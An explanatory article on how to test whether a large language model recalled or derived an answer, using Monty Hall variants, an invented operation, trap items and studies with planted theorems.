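# Retrieval in place of reasoning in large language models: how to test whether an answer was recalled or derived

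## What separates a retrieved answer from a derived one

A large language model's answers about chess, physics, law and philosophy usually agree with what experts have written. The model may have derived such an answer from the rules of the subject, or it may have retrieved an answer it absorbed in training. The difference seldom matters for familiar questions. It matters when a question differs from a familiar one only in a detail that changes the correct answer, because a retrieved answer stays the same.

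How much these models reason is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another, and its author, John Pavlus, says the evidence has given him whiplash. A team at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Then models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had published a solution to that problem, so the model cannot have recalled one, which shows that models derive some answers. But reading a particular answer will rarely show whether the model derived it.

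### Why training rewards both

Developers train a language model by splitting a very large amount of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The best pet is a dog" and the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is about 0.69; if it gave "dog" only 0.05, the loss is about 3. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After a great many repetitions, the predictions become very good. Companies add later rounds of training on material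 they have chosen, and "training text" here means the text from all of these rounds.

The training procedure doesn't dictate how the model arrives at its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* against the view that prediction must rest on word statistics. No rule yields the sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist", so a model can predict its last word with confidence only if the weights already link the name to the profession. For addition, a model could store every sum in its training text and get all of those right, but it would fail on unfamiliar pairs of numbers. A procedure for adding works for all pairs and takes up less room.

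Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a small model first stored sums and later learned a rule. The researchers trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. They never gave it the rule. Its accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on held-back sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, accuracy on the held-back sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then the model was turning numbers into angles on a circle and adding the angles, which works for any pair. The change came only when the researchers also penalised large weights, which puts a high penalty on storing a big table of sums.

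Unlike a one-layer model that does only clock arithmetic, large models keep their stored answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of them shortcuts and some principled, which run in parallel on the same question. Asking whether a model "reasons" is therefore too coarse, because the same model may derive its answer to one question and retrieve its answer to the next.

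### The basic terms

The generative structure of a domain is the set of premises and rules from which its true statements follow. The rules of chess determine the legal moves in every position, including positions that have never arisen in a game. Newton's laws determine the path of a thrown stone. A framework stated in prose can also have a generative structure if its premises are definite enough to draw conclusions from.

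A model derives an answer when it applies the generative structure to the case at hand. It retrieves an answer when it reproduces one stored in its weights during training, word for word or in paraphrase. A retrieval failure is an answer that fits the training text but does not follow from the generative structure of the case.

To show that a retrieval failure has occurred, an evaluator must find books, articles or web pages that give the same answer to a very similar question, and someone must have worked through the derivation for the actual case and reached a different answer. A wrong answer that appears nowhere in the literature could have any number of causes. If the answer does follow from the premises, there is no failure, however often it has been published.

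The logical finding also requires a precise question. If the premises leave a matter open, nobody can show that an answer fails to follow from them, so a vague question cannot expose a retrieval failure. Neither finding requires a look inside the model, which is useful because outsiders often have no access to the weights of the strongest models. However, this means the examiner has to infer the cause from the outcome.

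### The Monty Hall problem with two different hosts

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of an American game show. Steve Selvin posed it in a statistics journal in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous in a magazine column in 1990. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. Switching wins the car two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference.

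That figure depends on rules that the famous wording leaves out. Fallis and Lewis spell them out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The car is equally likely to be behind each door. The host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that hides a goat, and he always offers the switch. If both of the other doors hide goats, he picks between them at random. These rules and the laws of probability together make up the generative structure of the problem.

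We can use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. We multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host had two goats to choose from and would open door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If the car is behind door 3, he would never have opened it.

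A variant of the problem changes one rule. The host no longer avoids the car but opens one of the other two doors at random, and it happens to show a goat. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) credits this variant to Rosenthal, in whose version the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks a door open. If the car is behind door 2, this host opens door 3 only half the time, because he is equally likely to open door 2 and reveal the car. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

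| Car behind | Starting probability | Usual host opens door 3 and shows a goat | Product | Random host opens door 3 and shows a goat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (the contestant's) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of products | | | 1/2 | | 1/3 |
| Switching to door 2 wins | | | 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = **2/3** | | 1/6 ÷ 1/3 = **1/2** |

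*Quantum Entanglement in Time* (2020) uses the game to illustrate ideas about probability and gets the second result with a shorter calculation. A host who opens doors blindly reveals the car in a third of all games and a goat in the other two thirds. In a third of all games, he shows a goat and switching wins. Dividing 1/3 by 2/3 gives a 1/2 chance that switching wins once he has shown a goat.

A model that answers 2/3 to the random-host version of the Monty Hall problem has retrieved its answer, because 2/3 matches the large literature on the standard problem and does not follow from the rules in the question.

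What exactly the model retrieved is less certain, because the literature contains arguments as well as answers, and many of the arguments are bad. Fallis and Lewis collect more than twenty published explanations, by philosophers and mathematicians among others, that reach the right answer to the usual problem by invalid steps. In one popular version, the contestant's door starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. The host was not allowed to open that door, so his move reveals nothing about it, and its chance stays at 1/3. The remaining door must therefore have the other 2/3. This argument never uses the fact that the host avoids the car, so it applies word for word to the random host, where its answer of 2/3 is wrong. A model could write out the whole argument before answering without deriving anything from the rules in the question. Written steps are poor evidence of derivation if they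 come from a commentary or textbook.

Current models make this sort of mistake. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave probability problems to eight models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. One item was an altered problem, meaning a well-known problem changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. In this version of the Monty Hall problem, the three doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal for its return, so the contestant wants that sheep rather than the car. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors, choosing at random among those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Several models answered "switch". Avena, Bet and Busoni's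 companion collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), gives the correct answer as "Not Switch".

The table's method confirms it. If the contestant's door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host must show the ordinary sheep, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. If it hides the car, the host can show either sheep and shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot show that sheep, which contributes 0. The total is 1/2, so staying wins with probability 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3.

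Avena and colleagues attribute the "switch" answers to memorised patterns overriding the actual context. This is the most likely explanation, given that the models were almost perfect on most of the classic paradoxes in their original wording. But a model that lost track of the unusual prize and then calculated correctly would also have answered "switch", because a contestant who wanted the car in this same game should switch. A one-word answer cannot distinguish that misreading from a remembered solution. The random-host version is less ambiguous because the contestant's goal stays the same and only the host's rule changes.

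### Right and wrong, retrieved and derived

An answer can be right or wrong, and the model can have retrieved it or derived it. All four combinations occur. For the random-host question they look like this:

| | Derived | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The model weighs each door by how likely the host's move was, and gets 1/2 | The training text included the banana-peel variant, and the model repeats its answer, 1/2 |
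| Wrong | The model sets up the same weighing, slips in the arithmetic, and reports 1/3 | The model gives 2/3, the answer to the usual problem |

Only the bottom right cell is a retrieval failure. The top right cell is a problem for anyone who judges models by their scores, because it is indistinguishable from success.

A correct answer to the standard Monty Hall problem does not show whether a model derived or retrieved it, because the model would say 2/3 either way. The host's choice of door is informative because its probability depends on where the car is. Similarly, a model's answer is evidence about how the model produced it only if derivation and retrieval would give that answer with different probabilities. Asking more questions that both methods would answer identically does not help.

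Even a correct answer to the random-host question can be misleading, because there is a third way to reach 1/2. A model can cross out the door that the host opened and divide the probability equally between the remaining doors, a rule that Fallis and Lewis trace to a popular educational video about a different riddle. The rule ignores how likely the host was to open that door, so it gives 1/2 for both hosts, which is wrong for the usual host and right only by luck for the random one. Asking both questions would expose a model that relies on this rule, but not a model whose training text discussed both games, as many introductions to the problem do. A wrong answer is more informative, at least when it matches the published answer to a similar question. There are few ways to get 2/3 for the random host, and most of them depend on the literature about the usual one.

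### Neighbouring failures

Verbatim copying is narrower than retrieval. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a common test for copying, which gives the model 64 tokens from a document it saw in training and checks whether it continues with the next 48 tokens exactly. A retrieved answer will often fail that test. For example, a model may answer the Monty Hall problem with "Switch, because your odds rise to two in three", which may not match any document but still be a stored answer in new words. Copying is also sometimes the correct response, such as when someone asks for the text of a famous speech.

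Retrieval failures are harder to catch than hallucinations, the field's term for invented facts. When a model makes up a court case or a journal article, no source supports it. In a retrieval failure, the answer appears in many sources, so a reader who checks it against the literature will find it confirmed.

A calculation slip is an error in carrying out a derivation. A model that sets up the right products for the random host but then reports 1/3 has used the rules of the case and mishandled a fraction. Slips should scatter over many wrong values, whereas retrieved answers should cluster on the published one. A slip can also land on the published answer by chance, which is one reason not to diagnose a model from a single question.

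Finally, "retrieval" here means only recalling what training left in the weights. Engineers also use the word for fetching documents from a database or the web and adding them to the model's input. Merullo and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare closed-book questions, where the model must supply the fact itself, with open-book questions, where the input includes the relevant passage. A model with a search tool might find a page on the usual Monty Hall problem and misapply it to the version with a random host. Its answer would be just as wrong as one misapplied from memory, but it would be little evidence of what the weights contain.

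### Two other ways of drawing the line

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who evaluate models, draws a finer distinction than retrieved versus derived by separating memorization, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorization as reproducing a previously seen sequence of tokens almost exactly, an ability that usually survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension relies on learned associations between tokens and holds up under paraphrase. Reasoning is a search through intermediate concepts for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer. The model chooses each step and decides when to stop based on what the search has found so far.

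One of their test items requires the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a label that someone who had never met it could not work out by reasoning. In another item, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the choices include "populated areas"; the association between the two phrases is enough to answer it. In a third, a preschool programme improved the later school success of the children in a study, and the conclusion is that a similar programme would do the same for all children. To find the gap in this argument, the test-taker has to work out what the conclusion assumes and check each option against it. The gap is that many children in the larger group may already have had some other schooling.

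Retrieval, as defined above, covers memorization and much of comprehension. Derivation overlaps with reasoning but requires less. Working through the three doors with Bayes' rule takes a small, fixed number of steps and hardly any search, but it is still derivation because the result follows from the rules of the case. Nwadike and colleagues also argue that final-answer accuracy is not enough to determine which capacity produced a result, especially under contamination, when test questions or their answers have appeared in the training text.

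Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model has connected. In conceptual understanding, the model has joined many appearances of one thing into a single internal representation. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding links such representations into facts, like the one about Marie Curie, and can also keep track of a situation as it changes. Principled understanding means grasping a rule that unifies many facts, and their main example is the model that stopped storing sums and started adding angles. They also distinguish acquiring a rule in training (crystallized understanding) from discovering a new one on the spot (fluid understanding), at which language models have done less well.

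On this scheme, retrieval doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since a model that recalls a fact from its weights may well have state-of-the-world understanding of it. But when the model answers 2/3 for the random-host version of the Monty Hall problem, it isn't deriving that answer from the principle, even though it may have the principle. In work on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz cite, the model had a mechanism for judging validity, but mechanisms sensitive to how plausible the premises sounded could outweigh it.

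The two schemes disagree about the clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz place it at the top of their hierarchy. Nwadike and colleagues treat the same phenomenon, a late jump from stored examples to success on new ones, as a special case of comprehension. They warn against confusing it with reasoning, because the trained model runs a fixed computation without searching. Beckmann and Queloz's view is better for telling recalled answers from derived ones, because the model correctly adds pairs it has never seen by applying the rule that makes the sums correct. How many steps it takes, and whether it could have taken more, affect how powerful the procedure is but not whether the answer was derived.

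### A difference of degree

Even a derived answer depends partly on retrieval, because every derivation starts from something already known. A model that applies Bayes' rule to the random host learned the rule from its training text. Merullo and colleagues note that arithmetic and logic require new inferences, but that the model may remember the rules of inference and the axioms it starts from. Remembered procedures can also produce new answers. A pupil who has learned long division by rote can divide two numbers that nobody has divided before, and it is not obvious whether to count the result as recalled or derived.

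Merullo and colleagues place tasks on a continuum, with word-for-word recitation at one end and logical reasoning near the other. Recall of a fact such as the capital of France, which doesn't depend on any particular sentence, comes after recitation and is followed by arithmetic. Their experiments on model weights lend this ordering some support, since an edit that suppressed recitation also damaged arithmetic and closed-book recall but largely spared logical reasoning. *Reason to Rote* (2025) also found overlap between memorisation and generalisation. In models that had memorised faulty training examples, the memorising components overlapped heavily with those that handled new examples correctly, and the general-purpose components looked like a subset of the memorising ones. This suggests that memorisation builds on general mechanisms the model already has.

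The objection is right about the process. There is no natural place to draw a line between reciting a sentence and proving a new theorem, so "retrieved" and "derived" are best taken as names for the two ends of a range. The published but invalid argument about the three doors belongs somewhere in the middle, because a model that uses it has recalled a procedure and applied it to a new case.

The definition of a retrieval failure applies even when a model mixes recall with derivation, because it does not mention the process. It compares an answer with a body of text and with the premises of a case, and both comparisons have definite results. The important distinction is between recalling a rule and recalling a result. In the Monty Hall problem, someone who recalls Bayes' rule will say that switching wins with probability 2/3 if the host knowingly reveals a goat and 1/2 if the host reveals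 one by chance, while someone who recalls "switch, two in three" will give that answer in both cases.

So it is useful to ask which premises an answer depends on, and that dependence comes in degrees. Fallis and Lewis describe a lazy host who never reveals the car but finds door 2 hard to open, so he opens it only when he has to. If this host opens door 3, the chance that switching wins is again 1/2. If he opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3. A model might answer correctly for the random host and still say 2/3 for the lazy one. Its answers would then depend on whether the host avoids the car, but not on how he chooses between two goats.

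## Writing questions that follow from a framework but have never been published

A model that answers 1/2 for the random-host version of the Monty Hall problem may have derived the answer, or it may have read one of the many introductions that discuss that host. An evaluator can avoid this doubt by asking for a novel implication, which is a statement that follows from a framework but appears nowhere in the training text. Writing and using such questions takes six steps:

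1. State the premises in full.
2. Compute each answer by two independent methods, and keep it only if they agree.
3. Discard answers that somebody has published, and answers that the familiar account of the subject would also give.
4. Add trap items, which look as if a rule applies to them when it does not, and work out beforehand the wrong answer that the rule would give.
5. Before showing the model any material, ask it to state the result.
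6. Give the model the questions together with the framework, and compare its answers with those it gives under control conditions.

### An invented operation

Let ∗ be an operation on the whole numbers from 0 to 6, with a∗b = a + 2b modulo 7. To combine two numbers, we add the first to twice the second and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. This is the complete generative structure, and it settles every calculation with ∗. For example, 1∗1 = 3. With three ones, the result depends on the brackets:

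(1∗1)∗1 = 3∗1 = 3 + 2 = 5

1∗(1∗1) = 1∗3 = 1 + 6 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 0

Addition and multiplication are associative, so moving the brackets does not change the result. A model that has learned from ordinary arithmetic to ignore brackets might answer 5 to both questions. In general, (a∗b)∗c equals a + 2b + 2c, while a∗(b∗c) equals a + 2b + 4c. These agree only when c is 0, so they differ for six sevenths of all triples. Swapping the two numbers in a∗b changes the result just as often, because a∗b equals b∗a only when a and b are the same.

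Models sometimes fall back on a familiar meaning after reading a new definition. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three models 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". One problem redefined AB as A + B and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true because it means "A or B or not A or B". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both simplified it to B, which is correct under the usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition, but in another problem that redefined a NAND gate, it used the gate's textbook behaviour. Still, each model got five or six of the seven redefinition problems right, and seven problems are far too few to estimate how common the error is.

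The same method works for larger inventions. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote or collected 500 documents that contain new rules or facts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on them. With long documents, the expected answer may rely on something the author knew but never wrote down. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked for this by tracing about 17,500 of the benchmark's marking criteria back to the task or the document. It found a basis for 95.5% of them and no basis for only 0.4%. In the remaining cases, the extract was too short to judge. An evaluator should run a similar check before blaming a model for a wrong answer. This check matters most for frameworks stated in prose, because their premises seldom settle a question as completely as a formula does.

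### Two methods that must agree

A question about three ones is easy to check by eye. A better test item might ask for the combination of a hundred ones, grouped from the right so that the last two are combined first. Each additional 1 on the left doubles the running result and adds 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 for n ones. The powers 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on leave remainders that repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 1 when divided by 7, so 2¹⁰⁰ leaves 2 and the answer is 2 − 1 = 1. If the ones are grouped from the left instead, they give 1 + 2 × 99 = 199, which leaves a remainder of 3.

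The second method is a program that stores the 49 possible products in a table and makes 99 lookups in sequence. It uses no algebra, so a mistake in the formula would make the two methods disagree. It wouldn't catch a mistake in the definition. If the author had typed 2a + b in both places, the two methods would agree on the wrong answer. Somebody should therefore write the second method from the published wording of the question, not from the author's notes.

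Agreement between several language models is a poor substitute for an expert's derivation, because models trained on similar text can share the habits that the test is meant to detect. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built a set of 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Where the book gave no answer, they required models from three developers to agree, and an expert then re-derived the result. In their tests, 27 of 48 runs on a problem about effective gravity returned the same wrong value, so a vote among the models could have made that value the official answer.

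### Published answers and familiar answers

Mathematicians have carried out the third step with questions from their own research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions, which they had answered but never shared publicly. They kept the answers encrypted for a short time after the release. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, although it was hard to tell how much people had helped some of them.

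For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers ran four publicly available systems themselves on ten new problems. Moskowitz reports that 30 mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A few proofs were correct and differed significantly from the human authors' proofs, which is good evidence of derivation. But others followed published papers so closely, without citing them, that a journal would have rejected the proofs for plagiarism.

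A new statement may not need a new proof. A published argument for a neighbouring result may need only small changes, and a model that makes those changes has recalled most of the work. An evaluator should therefore search for the most closely related published results as well as for the question itself. If the question uses an invented operation or law, there is at least no literature under that name to search.

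The unpublished questions worth keeping are those for which the familiar method gives a definite answer and the premises give a different one. Even if nobody has ever published the value of (1∗1)∗0, it makes a poor question, because (1∗1)∗0 and 1∗(1∗0) both equal 3 and a model that ignores the brackets gets it right. For the same reason, a Monty Hall question with the usual host reveals little, even if the evaluator changes the doors to boxes and the car to a violin.

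### Trap items

Suppose the evaluator also gives the model a shortcut for ∗. When the brackets group from the left, the model can add the first number to twice the sum of the others. For ((1∗1)∗1)∗1 this gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, so the answer is 0. The evaluator then asks for 1∗(1∗(1∗1)). This is a trap item, because the question looks similar but the shortcut doesn't apply. The correct answer is 1, and a model that misapplies the shortcut will answer 0.

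Knowing in advance which wrong answer a misapplied rule would give lets the evaluator distinguish that error from a random slip. But each question about ∗ has only six possible wrong answers, so a random slip would give the predicted one about one time in six. Using several trap items, or a modulus much larger than 7, would make such coincidences rare.

Ran and colleagues wrote 67 trap items by changing one condition in each of 67 ordinary problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Some changes pushed an approximation outside its valid range, and others reversed a direction or replaced one quantity with a similar one. For each item, they stored the wrong answer the usual method would produce and checked that it differed from the correct one by at least 13%, well above the 5% error their marking allowed. They counted a model as caught by the trap only if every number it returned was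 within 2% of the predicted wrong value.

The unaltered problem served as a control. A model that cannot solve the original will probably fail the trap item too, but that failure doesn't show whether it answered from habit. Ran and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model failed a trap item when it had solved the original in the same run. Across nine model configurations, this rate ranged from 3% to 36%. On the clearest case of an approximation used outside its valid range, seven of the nine returned exactly the predicted wrong value.

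The 3% is probably too low. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 trap items and was also one of the models tested. In addition, Ran and colleagues admitted an item only if a leading model could solve it. This is a reasonable protection against unfair questions, but it excludes any trap that every leading model fails.

### The recall probe and the controls

The fifth step, the recall probe, has to come before the model is given any problems, because a model that has been shown a few worked cases may reconstruct the result from them. The evaluator describes the subject in words and asks whether the model can state a result about it. If it can, its later success may come partly from memory. If it can't, that is weaker evidence that later success comes from derivation, since a model may recognise and use a result that it failed to produce on request.

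With an invented framework, the evaluator can also ask the test questions without providing the document that contains the rules. When Dou and colleagues did this with a model, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so almost nothing in the benchmark could be answered from memory or by guesswork.

If a model does better after reading two pages of theory, the theory may have helped, but so might a longer prompt, a hint about what sort of method to try, or a worked example whose steps the model could copy. To find out which, the evaluator needs control conditions that give the model each of the other three without the theory.

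### Three planted theorems

Gao and Bi (2026) carried out nearly the whole procedure in *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* They invented three families of probability problems and, for each family, proved a theorem that makes the problems easy. They did not publish these "planted" theorems until the study was over.

In F1, coloured beads sit on a ring, and the colours are numbered from 0. Any three neighbouring beads (x, y, z) can change to (y, z, x + 1). The last two beads move one place left, while the first moves to the end and takes the next colour, with the highest colour wrapping round to 0. Forward moves happen at a rate f that depends on the three colours, and reverse moves happen at a rate g. The task is to work out the ring's long-run behaviour, which depends on the share of time it spends in each arrangement.

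The direct method needs one equation for every arrangement, and the rings in the test have between 14 million and 390 million arrangements. The planted theorem avoids this. Give each colour a weight, and let the weight of three beads be the product of their colours' weights. If a forward move turns the triple t into the triple t′, the net flow between them is

weight(t) × f(t) − weight(t′) × g(t′)

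Repeated forward moves eventually lead back to the triple they started from. If the net flow is the same at every step round each of these cycles, every triple gains as much as it loses. In that case, the long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of its beads' weights, and anyone who knows this only has to find the weights.

F2 also has beads on a ring, but a neighbouring pair (x, y) changes to (y, x + 1) at a rate that depends on the pair and the beads on either side of it. The long-run law is a product of weights M for neighbouring pairs of colours, because weights for single beads are no longer enough. A condition similar to the one in F1 determines M.

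In F3, particles in a box collide two at a time. Each colliding pair either vanishes or turns into another pair, and each collision has a penalty. The theorem assigns each kind of particle a weight so that the average weight removed by a collision equals its penalty. The expected total penalty until the box is empty is then the sum of the weights of all the particles. In the simplest case, there is one kind of particle with weight b, every collision has a penalty of 1, and a colliding pair has an even chance of vanishing or surviving. A collision removes a weight of 2b half the time, so b = 1, and a box of ten particles takes ten collisions to empty on average. With two kinds of particle, there are three possible pairs and so three equations for two weights. The theorem applies only if all three equations can hold at once.

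Gao and Bi checked each theorem against an exact calculation on small cases. The results agreed on all 60 random cases for F1 and on all 48 checks for each of the other families. About a fifth of the test problems were traps, where the theorem's condition fails. In F3, for instance, they changed a solvable problem by making one pair more likely to vanish, so that no set of weights satisfied every equation. Applying the theorem anyway gives one predictable wrong number.

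For the recall probe, they described each process to two models and asked each model four times whether it knew of a published result about the process and what result it would conjecture. None of the answers contained the condition for F1 or F2, or the general law for F3. Most of the answers about F3 did give the special case in which all the particles have equal weight, which follows from textbook methods, so the models had a partial result to start from.

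### Using a stated theorem

The main solver was Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. It received either neutral padding, a general hint to look for a product form or a conserved quantity, or the full theorem. Gao and Bi padded or cut every text to the same length and discarded any run where the lengths differed by more than 1%. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per answer, the model solved 2% of the ordinary F1 problems with padding only, 8% with the hint and 78% with the theorem. Prompt length cannot explain the gain from 2% to 78%, and the general hint accounts for little of it.

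They also used classic coin-toss problems, partly to try more controls. A typical problem is to find the average number of tosses needed for a pattern such as heads-tails-heads (HTH) to appear. The mathematician John Conway found a quick method. For a fair coin, the average is the sum of 2ᵏ over every length k at which the first k tosses of the pattern match the last k. HTH matches itself at lengths 1 and 3, so the average wait is 2 + 8 = 10 tosses. HTT matches itself only at length 3, so the average wait is 8.

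Conway's method raised the solver's accuracy from 37% to 83%. An unrelated theory of the same length made no clear difference, and neither did worked solutions that used Conway's method without stating it. If the solver were merely imitating nearby text, the worked solutions should have helped. Changing the symbols and stories in the problems didn't reduce the gain from Conway's method.

But much of the gain came from the solver finishing within its token limit more often. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, it ran out on 59% of its attempts at the coin problems without the theory and on 14% with it. When Gao and Bi raised the limit to 32,000, accuracy without the theory rose to 65%, and the theory added only 26 points. They then gave F1 to a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. It finished 58% of its attempts without the theorem, all with correct answers, and 99% with it.

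That 58% is some of the best evidence of derivation in the study. The model had only the description of the process, and nobody had published the theorem or the answers. It must have worked out the answers from the rules, using whatever general methods it remembered from textbooks. A tight token limit would have lowered the score and hidden this ability, so an evaluator should always record how many answers the model failed to finish.

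When the prompt included the theorem, the solver misapplied it on 22% of the F2 traps and 47% of the F3 traps. On F2, it almost never gave the predicted wrong answer under the other conditions, so the theorem itself caused the errors. The F1 traps offer no useful comparison because the solver got nearly all of them wrong under every condition. The F2 and F3 errors show that a model can carry out a rule correctly without first checking that it applies. They are not retrieval failures as defined here, because the rule came from the prompt and not from the training text.

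A stated framework also helps less when it doesn't settle the question. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, Terence Tao and Damek Davis announced a competition to test how well a short "cheat sheet" could carry the results of 22 million true-or-false algebra problems. Each problem asks whether one law implies another for every possible operation, associative or not. For example, the law (a∗b)∗(c∗d) = (a∗c)∗(b∗d) does not imply associativity. The ∗ operation is a counterexample because it obeys this law, with both sides equal to a + 2b + 2c + 4d, but isn't associative.

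Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, tried more than 40 prompts on these problems. Without notes, the open model gpt-oss-120b recognised 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones, so it was heavily biased towards answering "true". His best notes raised its overall accuracy on one set of 400 problems from about 60% to 79%. On the competition's official problems, the same notes lowered its accuracy, although a simpler version helped. The contrast with F1 makes sense because Gao and Bi's theorem reduces a problem to a short calculation, whereas no method can settle every implication of this kind, and Cázares's notes were a collection of useful counterexamples and rules of thumb.

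### Finding the theorem from examples

Gao and Bi also tested whether a model could discover the planted theorems. They gave a model 30 training problems from one family, with their answers, and asked it to write a short note that would help a student solve new problems of the same kind. The model never saw the theorem or the test problems. They then put the note in the solver's prompt and measured how much it helped. The stronger of the two note-writing models, a version of Qwen3-235B trained for long reasoning, wrote three independent notes for each family.

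They measured success with a recovery ratio, R, which is the share of the real theorem's benefit that the model's notes provide:

R = (accuracy with the notes − accuracy without theory) ÷ (accuracy with the real theorem − accuracy without theory)

A ratio of 1 means the notes were as useful as the theorem, and 0 means they were no use. It is negative if the notes did harm. On F1, the solver scored 0.02 without theory and 0.78 with the theorem. With the stronger model's three notes it scored 0.40, 0.43 and 0.59, an average of about 0.473. The recovery ratio is therefore

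R = (0.473 − 0.02) ÷ (0.78 − 0.02) = 0.453 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.60

The results below cover all four families but exclude the trap items. The token limit was 12,000 for F1 and 32,000 for the other three.

| Family | No theory | General hint | Real theorem | Model's three notes | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (triples of beads) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.59 | 0.60 |
| F2 (pairs of beads) | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.82 | all about 0 | 0.003 |
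| F3 (collisions) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.01, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Coin patterns (classic) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.74, 0.96, 0.82 | 0.81 |

Before the runs, Gao and Bi decided to count a discovery as successful if R reached 0.5 and the notes clearly beat the general hint. F1 met both criteria. Two of the three notes contained the planted condition, and when the researchers followed those notes literally, they got the right result on every training and test problem and rejected all 12 traps. The solver still scored well below 0.78 with the notes, mainly because it ran out of tokens more often. In another case, one step of a recipe was off by one, and 18 of the solver's answers exactly matched the resulting wrong value.

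On F2, two of the three notes described the correct form of the answer, a product of weights for neighbouring pairs, but neither included the condition that determines those weights. One tied them to detailed balance, a common textbook assumption that each move is as frequent as its reverse, which is not the condition F2 requires. A reader who compared that note with the real theorem might have given it partial credit, even though a solver could not compute the answer from it.

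F3 shows that the average can mislead, because its ratio of 0.48 matches none of the three notes. Two notes contained the full theorem and raised the solver's accuracy to nearly 100%. The third contained a wrong formula, which the solver used, and accuracy fell to 1%, far below the 37% it reached with no theory. On average, the notes also did no better than the general hint, which raised accuracy to 72%, so the solver needed only general guidance on this family.

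The coin patterns were the control for memory. The model recovered 81% of the benefit, more than on any planted family, but two of its four answers to the recall probe had already named Conway, so Gao and Bi don't count this as a discovery. The probe was flawed because its wording, taken from the bead problems, referred to the wrong quantity, and they did not rerun the corrected version on this model. The gap between 81% and the other ratios is only a rough guide to the contribution of memory, because the families also differ in difficulty.

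The ratio is unreliable when the theorem barely raises the solver's accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero. Gao and Bi required each planted theorem to raise accuracy by at least 20 points in a trial run. They dropped a family about electrical networks because the solver scored about 12% with the theory and 13% without it. On another family, about counting colourings, the solver scored at least 86% with no help, so the theorem could add at most 14 points. The ratio also depends on the solver. For the same F1 notes, the ratio was only 0.33 with Qwen3.6-27B limited to 32,000 tokens, where nearly every attempt without the theorem reached that limit.

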